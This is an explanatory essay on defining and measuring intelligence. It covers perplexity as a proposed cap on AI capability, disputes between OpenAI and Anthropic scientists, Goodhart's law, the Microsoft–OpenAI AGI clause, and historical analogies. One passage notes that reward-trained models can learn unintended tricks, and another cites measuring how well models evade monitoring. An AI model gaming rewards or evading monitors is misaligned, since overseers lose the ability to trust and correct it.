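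$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a model gives the last three words of the sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and e to the power of 1.39 is about 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words.

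OpenAI measures its models on its internal source code, which it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and a recent model has reached about 0.76. With natural logarithms, these are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, and the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 47 percent. Both probabilities are high because much of any program is easy to predict, such as the bracket that closes an expression.

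### Why prediction might track intelligence

Pachocki argues that most methods in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He treats prediction and compression as equivalent. A good compressor saves space by giving shorter codes to more probable data. A word with a probability of 1/2 needs one bit, one with 1/4 needs two, and one with 1/8 needs three, so the three words together take six bits. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would take about 1.43 million bits with GPT-3.5 as the predictor and about 1.10 million with the recent model.

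One reason prediction has to do with intelligence is that some text is predictable only to a reader who understands it. For example, programmers often write a function and then a test that gives the right output for one input. A model that reliably predicts this output for new functions must work out what those functions do. Chen also found prediction the most promising of his six candidates, though not sufficient by itself.

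Pachocki supports the argument with OpenAI's own measurements, which the company had not published before.

| Model | Log-perplexity | New abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

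He reports that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single thread of the company's internal chat. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research, perhaps from 2027. He points out that benchmarks become less useful as models master them, as happened with the first two versions of ARC, whereas perplexity has remained the same measure for years.

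Four points in a sequence are weak evidence that better prediction caused the new abilities. Developers were improving almost everything else about their models in the same years, so many other quantities would correlate with the same abilities. The measurements also didn't let anyone predict which abilities would appear. Pachocki expects further important ones between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know which, and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. A pupil's grades can be roughly predicted from an IQ score, but so far perplexity can be used to predict only that a model with a lower score will be able to do something new.

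In the commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that log-perplexity in OpenAI's data barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet few users would have said that OpenAI's models barely improved in that time. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all the progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

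### The limits OpenAI proposes

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to go beyond a certain level, set by perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour. His example is a successor to the current monitoring method, which relies on reading the reasoning that models write out. After reaching the milestone, developers would move on to the next limit. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki also wants companies to agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims, but he does not say where the first limit should be.

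A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, broadened the proposal's aim. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

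The comparison with IQ is misleading in one important respect, because an IQ score compares someone with other people, while perplexity has no human scale. Hardly any programmer could assign sensible probabilities to every next token in OpenAI's code, and one who did worse at this than GPT-3.5 could still be a much better engineer. So nobody could tell from a limit of 0.70 alone how far a model exceeded people. Altman and Brockman state their aim in the broad, everyday sense of being smarter than people, and they would need other tests to connect that aim to the number.

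Pachocki concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. It doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Each company measures perplexity on its own data. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, because programmers make some arbitrary choices that no model could predict. If the lowest possible value is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.66, the same fall removes 80 percent, which might bring a much larger jump in ability.

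### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own curve in return. But Anthropic, like the other company, measures loss on its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare how fast the two curves fall but not the loss values themselves, since one company's code may be more repetitive than the other's.

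His main objection concerns the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, in which developers reward a model for good results at tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. Kaplan compares loss with a capability index, and the figures for four OpenAI models show how far the two can diverge.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
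| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict OpenAI's code equally well, but o1 had much more training in reasoning and scores 15.5 points higher. If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, the rule would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet follow the same pattern, with nearly equal loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

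The table also gives Pachocki some support. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the extra training in reasoning, and the one with the lower perplexity scored 10 points higher. Among models with similar later training, those that predict better may well be more capable.

The capability index is not a neutral standard either. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organization that devised the original index, explains that it combines results from many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a statistical method from human testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders would find this index nearly as hard to check as a company's perplexity on its own code.

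Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model trained by reward learns whatever earns the reward, which can include tricks its developers did not intend. A cap meant to give people time to understand their models could therefore lead companies to build models that are harder to trust.

Nobody has tried such a cap, but Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under one. Using 19 downloadable reasoning models, he fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the public version of the capability index from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. If that held under a cap, models would gain about 14 points in two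 years instead of 27. The share of progress that would continue could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 75 percent.

Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and adds that this might still be worthwhile or even the right amount of slowing. The estimate comes from years when developers could also improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move money and staff to methods that were still allowed, so the slowdown could be smaller. He also cautions that results from downloadable models may not apply to the leading companies' models.

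Mowshowitz takes a position between the two companies. He considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, but says it leaves out "at least half the picture" and is hard to compare between companies. He asked Anthropic and Google to publish their figures anyway, because the trend across each company's own models would be informative even if the values couldn't be compared between companies. He also complained that Anthropic hadn't named a concrete alternative. Kaplan replied four days later and suggested tracking overall capability together with how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

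The two chief scientists disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and had already conceded that perplexity doesn't reflect later training. They still disagree about how much weight perplexity should carry. The weight matters a great deal because limits based on the other measurements would have to restrain the kind of training that produced o3.

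### From a measure to a limit

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. A measure usually tracks what we care about only under certain conditions, and people who gain from a particular result have a reason to change those conditions. Tolman did not face this problem when he timed rats, because they could not interfere with the clock.

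For years OpenAI used perplexity while trying to build better models, so it had nothing to gain from a misleading score. Because lower perplexity is better, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, and a company close to that minimum would want a good model to appear worse at prediction than it is. Most worries about cheating on AI benchmarks concern the opposite case, in which developers want a high score.

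One way to get both is to change the number without changing the model's abilities. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z because it gives every token containing Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity on a text with one Z is infinite, however capable it is. A less extreme version would be enough to pass under a limit. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and a model at 0.76 gives each of them a probability of only 10⁻⁴⁰. Each Z adds about 92 to the sum, so the average rises to about 0.85, and hardly anyone using the model would notice.

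An inspector would probably catch that trick, but ordinary design decisions, such as how to divide text into tokens, can also change the number. If a text of 1,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, the total is 800. A model that divides the same text into 900 longer tokens and predicts it equally well gets 800/900, or 0.89. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ivanov avoided this problem by adjusting his figures so that they did not depend on how each model divides text.

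It would be harder to prevent a company from changing the model's abilities without changing the number. The company could include less code in pretraining, which would raise the model's perplexity on code, and then teach the model to program by reinforcement learning. An inspector couldn't call this cheating, because deciding how much code to include is a normal part of pretraining. The model might then program as well as one the limit forbids.

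Cronbach and Meehl's methods can help establish whether perplexity tracks ability now, but evidence gathered before a limit is imposed can't show that it will still do so afterwards. A rule-maker therefore also has to consider how people would respond to the rule. Replacing perplexity with the capability index would not be enough, because a company near a limit on the index could choose harder benchmarks or train a model to do badly on them.

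Limits can be useful despite Goodhart's law. Speed limits prevent deaths even though speed is only loosely related to danger, since driving at 50 kilometres an hour is safe on a dry, empty road and reckless on ice. They work partly because a driver cannot easily make a speed camera record the wrong speed. A limit on AI would work better if the companies didn't measure their own models. An outside evaluator could test every model on the same private text, written after the models' training data ended, which would also make the companies' values comparable. Kaplan proposes evaluators who work inside the companies. This would address more than the choice of text, because someone who can see how a company trains a model can ask why it left out half the code.

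### When did OpenAI have to achieve AGI?

Perplexity is easy to compute but may not measure the right thing. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had the opposite problem, because it depended on a broad concept that mattered to both companies but that neither could measure.

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019. Under their original arrangement, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. TechRadar describes this "AGI clause" as rather vague and says only OpenAI could invoke it. OpenAI would therefore have had a stake in its own decision, since declaring AGI would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft.

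The definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would not have settled an argument. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at every office job but cannot cook, nurse or lay bricks. If office work accounts for 55 percent of wages but 40 percent of working hours, the system outperforms people at most economically valuable work when measured by wages, but not by hours. The charter doesn't specify which measure to use. Each company's lawyers would have chosen the one that suited their client, and both readings would have been reasonable.

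The companies reportedly agreed on a threshold that avoids this difficulty. monkfrom.earth, a personal blog that traces the history of the clause, dates the threshold to December 2024 and puts it at roughly $100 billion in profit. This is an absurd definition of general intelligence, because a company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre chatbot with a billion subscribers, while a machine that matched the best human minds would earn nothing if its makers gave it away. But accountants can add up profits, and courts have long experience with disputes about accounts, so two companies that could never agree on what intelligence is might still agree on whether profits had reached the threshold.

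A profit threshold is subject to Goodhart's law, because companies have some freedom over when they report income and expenses. OpenAI could also have delayed reaching the threshold by spending more on research. But manipulating audited accounts by tens of billions of dollars is difficult and often illegal, whereas interpreting "most economically valuable work" generously would have been legal.

In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide, and Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not give the definition that the panel would apply. Contracts and laws often rely on terms that are not precisely defined. Courts regularly decide whether someone took "reasonable care", which nobody can measure, and the standard works because both sides have to accept the court's decision. A broad definition can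 therefore work in a contract if the contract names someone to apply it and makes their decision final. In effect, AGI would have been whatever the panel verified for the purposes of the contract, just as intelligence for Boring was whatever the tests measured.

Experts might have found it difficult to verify AGI. When GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer moves than most people, ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, and experts using other definitions could disagree in good faith. Two panels of five might therefore reach different answers. A great deal of money would depend on who sat on the panel, because OpenAI was to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20 percent. On revenue of $50 billion a year, a one-year delay in the panel's decision would be worth $10 billion to Microsoft.

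The companies had already made some of their terms independent of the panel. Microsoft's rights to models and products were to last through 2032 whether or not OpenAI achieved AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI before OpenAI declared AGI, the agreement limited the computing power of those models. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but it is an even cruder measure of intelligence than perplexity because a better-designed model can do more with less computing power.

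In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI still said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, according to the software developer Simon Willison, who has collected the successive wordings. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. Payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive.

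monkfrom.earth describes this history as a series of redefinitions, each of which took more of the meaning out of AGI. That is too simple. A panel is a way of applying a definition and doesn't have to change it, and a panel of experts would have come much closer to the ordinary meaning of AGI than a profit threshold did. The companies seem to have discovered that they didn't need the concept. Both wanted to know how long the payments and the licence would last, and a date answers that better than any definition of intelligence. Since Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, they also no longer need AGI to end its exclusivity.

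Companies that want to limit dangerous AI could use a number, rather than a date, to decide when a panel must review a model, because a date doesn't show what the model can do. For example, a log-perplexity below 0.70 could trigger a pause until outside evaluators had tested the model. A large rise on a capability index would need to trigger a pause too, or companies could avoid review by using reinforcement learning to improve a model without lowering its log-perplexity below the threshold. Companies would still have some reason to manipulate both numbers, but less than under a fixed cap, because a safe model that crossed a threshold would be delayed rather than prohibited.

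## Can research proceed without a definition of intelligence?

Microsoft and OpenAI found they could do without a definition of AGI once they had agreed on dates. Researchers don't have that option, but many think they can study intelligence before agreeing on what it is. Neisser and colleagues were not dismayed that two dozen theorists had given two dozen definitions, remarking that "scientific research rarely begins with fully agreed definitions", though it may lead to them.

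In *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016), the psychologist Richard Haier says his colleagues have agreed on a definition well enough for a century of progress. He expects the definition to change as they learn more, as the definitions of "atom" and "gene" did. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, and physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms.

*Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences* (2016) calls the complaint about missing definitions stale, and quotes the astronomer Mike Brown on the official definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Brown says no other word in astronomy has such a lawyerly definition, because astronomers work with concepts instead. A star, for example, is a collection of gas that gives off energy from internal fusion. That is a definition by most standards, so Brown's objection is to drawing exact boundaries. Astronomers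 can leave the boundaries vague because they can measure an object's mass and orbit without deciding what to call it.

### What counted as a self-driving car?

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2013 that AI researchers don't need to wait for a precise definition of intelligence. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* compares artificial general intelligence with the self-driving car, which people had defined in various vague ways since the 1930s. One early idea was a car that followed a buried cable. A modified 1955 Studebaker could detect obstacles with sound waves and brake, but someone had to program every turn in advance. In 2005, several robotic cars finished a 132-mile off-road course given only the route's coordinates. Engineers never agreed which of these was the first self-driving car, and the disagreement doesn't seem to have slowed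 their work much.

In a footnote, Muehlhauser concedes that the engineers had many precise measures, including accident rates, speed, how often a car got stuck, and how much of the time it ran unassisted. Chollet credits shared contests, such as the 2005 race, with much of the progress. So the engineers could tell whether their cars were improving, even though they lacked an agreed definition of the goal.

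Even these measures depended on decisions about what to count. Muehlhauser describes a car called Navlab as fully autonomous for 98.2 percent of a drive across the United States in 1995. But the computer only steered, while the researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. The figure is a good measure of automatic steering. Anyone who quotes it as the computer's share of the driving assumes, perhaps without noticing, that steering is the only part of driving that counts.

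Muehlhauser still uses a working definition, because he thinks a term that carries no information is useless. He starts from Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence as achieving goals in many environments, and adds that an agent seems more intelligent if it gets the same results with fewer resources. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", or success at achieving goals divided by the resources used.

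The division gives odd results if taken literally. Suppose two programs each achieve 80 percent of their goals, one with 10 units of computing power and the other with 40. Their scores are 8 and 2, which seems reasonable. But a trivial program that achieves 2 percent of its goals with a tenth of a unit scores 20, higher than both. Muehlhauser calls the definition imprecise. It works well enough as a reminder to consider the resources a program uses, but it would need revision before anyone used it to rank machines.

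### Dropping the word

In *The g Factor*, the psychologist Arthur Jensen (1998) proposed that his colleagues stop using the word "intelligence" for differences between people and keep it for what the nervous system of a species makes possible, such as perception, learning and problem solving. In that sense, all biologically normal people have the same intelligence. He thought it was hopeless to seek an agreed definition of intelligence as a difference between people, and compared the word to "phlogiston", the imaginary substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

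Jensen proposed starting from single acts that observers can agree on, such as answering "four" to "what is two plus two?" or hitting middle C on a piano. An act shows an ability if the person can repeat it more reliably than chance would allow, if there is an objective standard for doing it well, and if it has some generality. Psychologists can then measure many mental abilities, compute the correlations between them and study g. He thought formal definitions were essential to this work, but regarded them as conventions that only have to be clear enough for their purpose.

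Dropping the word "intelligence" removes a good deal of pointless argument and lets psychologists report a correlation between g and school grades without deciding whether g is intelligence. But Jensen's examples of acts include jumping over a hurdle and parallel parking, so somebody has to decide which abilities are mental before computing the factor. Deciding that requires a broad idea of the mind, whatever word we use for it. The comparison with phlogiston is also weak. Chemists dropped phlogiston because oxygen explained burning better, whereas Jensen wanted to drop "intelligence" because psychologists used it in too many ways.

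James Flynn, who documented the rise in IQ scores, answered Jensen in an exchange with Haier and Sternberg. He agreed that scientists need measured concepts to make and check predictions, but thought they also need a general concept to put the tests in context. In Flynn's view, if two people have equal opportunity, the more intelligent one learns better or faster to solve the problems that people in their time and place consider important.

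Flynn's example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle test that psychologists had hoped would be fair to all cultures. On a scale where the Dutch average in 1982 was 100, the average in 1952 was 80. From the scores alone, we would conclude that the average Dutch person of 1952 was less intelligent than about 90 percent of Dutch people thirty years later. Flynn rejects this conclusion and argues that the Dutch had come to give more importance to the kind of logic that schools teach. He could not have argued this if he had taken intelligence to be only the score.

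### Hidden definitions

Chollet thinks a field without an explicit definition will work from an unstated one. In 2019 he complained that AI researchers were still fascinated by beating people at board and video games. They chose projects as if intelligence were skill at games, though few of them would have defined it that way.

His best evidence comes from earlier decades, when many researchers thought of the mind as a collection of fixed programs, each for its own task. Until the mid-1980s, AI textbooks often didn't mention learning at all. If intelligence consists of ready-made skills, a programmer can write them one by one, and building a machine to learn them seems needlessly roundabout.

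But part of that definition was stated openly. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1968 that AI is the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. An openly stated definition can still mislead people, but it is easier to criticize. Games also attracted researchers because they come with scores.

Chollet also argued that AI had succeeded only at narrow tasks because researchers could say precisely what they wanted only for those tasks. Later progress counts against this. Between 2019 and 2026, developers built models that can write software, prove theorems and learn Chollet's own games, although they still don't agree on a definition of intelligence. They worked instead to improve numbers, including perplexity and benchmark scores.

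Physics offers a better example of the danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Newton declined to define time and space because everyone knew what they were. Physicists then worked successfully for about two centuries before Einstein found the gap in their idea of simultaneity. Bridgman thought Einstein's revolution would have been unnecessary if physicists had looked for such gaps earlier. That is too optimistic, since Einstein also needed evidence about light, but the case shows that an undefined concept can work well for a long time and then fail when people apply it to something new. The same could happen with intelligence, a concept that psychologists developed by studying people and that AI researchers are now applying to machines.

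### What the Wright brothers could measure

Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, reports a talk by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher who helped invent the diffusion models that generate images. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that the Wright brothers never needed to define flying precisely. People could argue about whether their machine really flew, since birds stayed up longer and had far better control, but anyone could see that aeroplanes were improving. In the same way, we can see AI improving without a definition of intelligence.

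The Wrights' first powered flight in 1903 covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, and in 1905 they flew 24 miles in about 39 minutes. They may have lacked a definition of flight, but they could measure distance and time. Those measurements alone don't show why the flights mattered, because balloonists had been staying up for hours since the eighteenth century. The brothers had a more specific goal. Orville Wright later explained that in 1903, for the first time, a machine had lifted a man by its own power, flown forward without losing speed, and landed on ground as high as its starting point. That comes close to a definition of powered flight, but he published it ten years after the flight, to show why it counted as the first, so it also supports Muehlhauser's view that precision comes late.

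Intelligence researchers have instruments too, and IQ tests are very reliable. Jensen reports that their reliability is usually .90 to .95, which means that only 5 to 10 percent of the variation in scores is measurement error, compared with a reliability of about .50 for blood pressure. But reliability doesn't show that a test measures the right thing. IQ points also aren't a fixed unit like feet, because a score mainly shows where someone stands among other people. And IQ tests don't work equally well on different kinds of subject, as a tape measure does on a bird and an aeroplane.

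Another problem with AI benchmarks is that scores on a new test aren't on the same scale as scores on the test it replaced. Perplexity avoids this problem, but people don't want low perplexity for its own sake, as they wanted aeroplanes that could fly a long way.

Sohl-Dickstein's argument still works when every reasonable measure gives the same ranking. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and his colleagues graded, and equally well on the other three. GPT-5 can't come out behind however we weight the abilities, so nobody needs a definition to see the improvement. But whether GPT-5 is more intelligent than a seven-year-old depends on how much we think each ability matters, because GPT-5 knows far more mathematics, while the child can remember tomorrow what happened today.

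According to Vastola, Sohl-Dickstein mainly objected to people who refuse to see progress because they dislike the existing definitions of general intelligence. Vastola agrees with this objection, but thinks a rough definition helps researchers work out what they are looking for. He defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals under constraints".

Vastola explains the last two words with an imaginary book that gives the best response to every possible situation. He would call the book intelligent, but it would not fit in the observable universe. Real minds have limited space, time and energy, so they have to use rules. For example, there are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and hardly anyone memorizes them all. Someone who can carry needs only the 100 sums of single digits, though using the rule takes longer than remembering an answer and leaves more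 room for mistakes. Including constraints in the definition leads researchers to ask how a mind trades memory against time and accuracy, a question they might miss if they looked only at the answers. The definition is too vague to measure anything, but it is useful for choosing what to study.

### From warm hands to thermometers

Temperature is probably the best example of a vague idea that became exact before anyone settled its definition. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

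People first judged temperature by how warm things felt. In the early seventeenth century they built instruments in which trapped air, as it warmed, pushed a liquid along a glass tube. These had no standard scale and showed only whether something had become warmer or cooler. People trusted them because the liquid's movement usually matched what they felt.

Then people began to use the instruments to correct their sensations. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives one reading. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched what their hands felt. It is still reasonable to believe the thermometer over the hands here, because the hands contradict each other and the thermometer matches most of what people feel in other cases.

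To put numbers on a thermometer's scale, investigators needed something that was always at the same temperature. They considered melting butter and the air in deep cellars before settling on freezing and boiling water. But the temperature of boiling water varies with air pressure and with the vessel. They discovered these variations with thermometers that were still quite crude, and used what they learned to make better ones.

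The degrees in between were harder to settle. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam, yet disagree between those points. In figures from the 1830s that Chang reproduces, when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. Nobody's hand is sensitive enough to decide between 44 and 50. Nor could anyone check which liquid expands evenly, because that would require a thermometer already known to be right. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault settled for checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass did not, but air thermometers did better.

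William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a definition that didn't depend on any particular substance. It uses an ideal engine, which takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work, and passes the rest to something cold. The ratio of the two temperatures equals the ratio of the two amounts of heat:

$$\frac{T_{\text{hot}}}{T_{\text{cold}}} = \frac{Q_{\text{hot}}}{Q_{\text{cold}}}$$

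An ideal engine running between boiling water and melting ice would take in about 1,366 units of heat for every 1,000 it passed on to the ice. If we also set the difference between their temperatures at 100 degrees, the ice must be at 100/0.366, or about 273 degrees above absolute zero, and the boiling water at about 373. Nobody can build an ideal engine, but Thomson and James Joule measured how real gases behave when they expand, and physicists used the results to correct gas thermometers.

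The everyday concept of heat changed as well. Melting ice absorbs as much heat as it would take to warm the resulting water from 0 to about 80 degrees Celsius, yet a thermometer in the slush stays at 0. In the eighteenth century Joseph Black concluded that the amount of heat is different from its intensity, or temperature, though people had mixed the two together in ordinary talk about warmth.

### How a broad idea and a test can correct each other

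Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". Investigators start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. Boring hoped for something similar when he said that later observation might extend his definition of intelligence.

A school could do the same on a small scale. Suppose a teacher ranks 30 pupils by how bright they seem, and a psychologist gives them ten tasks. Nine tasks rank the pupils in roughly the teacher's order. The psychologist drops the tenth, threading beads, because it doesn't. The nine tasks place a quiet girl third, although the teacher had ranked her twentieth. After talking with her for an hour, the teacher realizes that she understands the lessons well and that he had been partly ranking pupils by how much they talk. He then notices a boy who scores badly but can find the fault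 in a broken bicycle faster than anyone else. The psychologist adds a fault-finding task and, with the new test, finds two more pupils like him.

The teacher's idea of a bright pupil and the psychologist's test have both improved, though neither person began with a correct definition of intelligence. They made progress only because they had two sources of evidence and used each to correct the other. The boy with the bicycle would not have counted as evidence if the psychologist had defined intelligence as just the score on the nine tasks, and the teacher would have kept underrating the girl if he had trusted only his impressions.

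Psychologists have gone through parts of this process. They first checked tests against teachers' judgements and later used the tests to correct those judgements. They also divided the general idea of intelligence into fluid and crystallized abilities, which change differently with age, much as Black separated heat from temperature. The tests could also correct some popular beliefs. Linn (1989) describes one such belief, that intelligence is fixed at birth. It leads people to expect a test of "real intelligence" to measure an unalterable capacity, and to reject every test because none does.

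Thermodynamics gave Thomson his definition of temperature and eventually let physicists work out how far wrong mercury and alcohol thermometers were when they disagreed. Psychologists have no equivalent theory, and no agreed way to do the same for tests of intelligence. In a study that Neisser and colleagues describe, Zambian and English children copied patterns in three materials. The Zambian children did better with wire, the English children did better with pencil and paper, and the two groups did equally well with clay. The equal results don't show that clay is the fair test, just as readings of 44 and 50 degrees don't show that the true temperature is 47.

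The theory of g might have guided corrections to intelligence tests, but psychologists don't agree on what g is. Neisser and colleagues list four accounts of it: a statistical regularity, a kind of mental energy, a general ability for abstract reasoning, and an index of how fast the brain processes information. These accounts would lead to different corrections. If g is the brain's processing speed, a test that depends heavily on schooling contains an error to remove, but if g is only a regularity in the scores, there is no underlying quantity for the test to measure incorrectly.

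Repeated correction can also stall. Psychologists have been trying to measure social intelligence since the 1920s, but for decades their tests were hard to distinguish from tests of verbal ability. *Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences* attributes much of the recent progress to researchers who gave up measuring social intelligence as a whole and studied narrower abilities, such as emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, understand, manage and use emotions. The broad idea kept researchers looking for something the existing tests missed, but they needed narrower ideas to measure it well.

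Extending a scale to something new is harder still. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. He estimated that silver melts at about 4,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but the correct figure is about 1,760. His clay gave fairly repeatable results, so repeating the measurement would not have exposed the mistake. Other investigators exposed it with different methods, based on the expansion of platinum and of air, which gave results much closer to one another than to his.

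Researchers who measure the intelligence of machines are in a similar position, except that their methods don't yet agree. The model Inkling 2 Small solved nearly all the original ARC puzzles but did very badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3, although both tests are meant to measure how well a system copes with something new. Researchers can keep testing models without deciding what intelligence is, but they can't know which of those two results is more like Wedgwood's until other measures, built in different ways, begin to agree.
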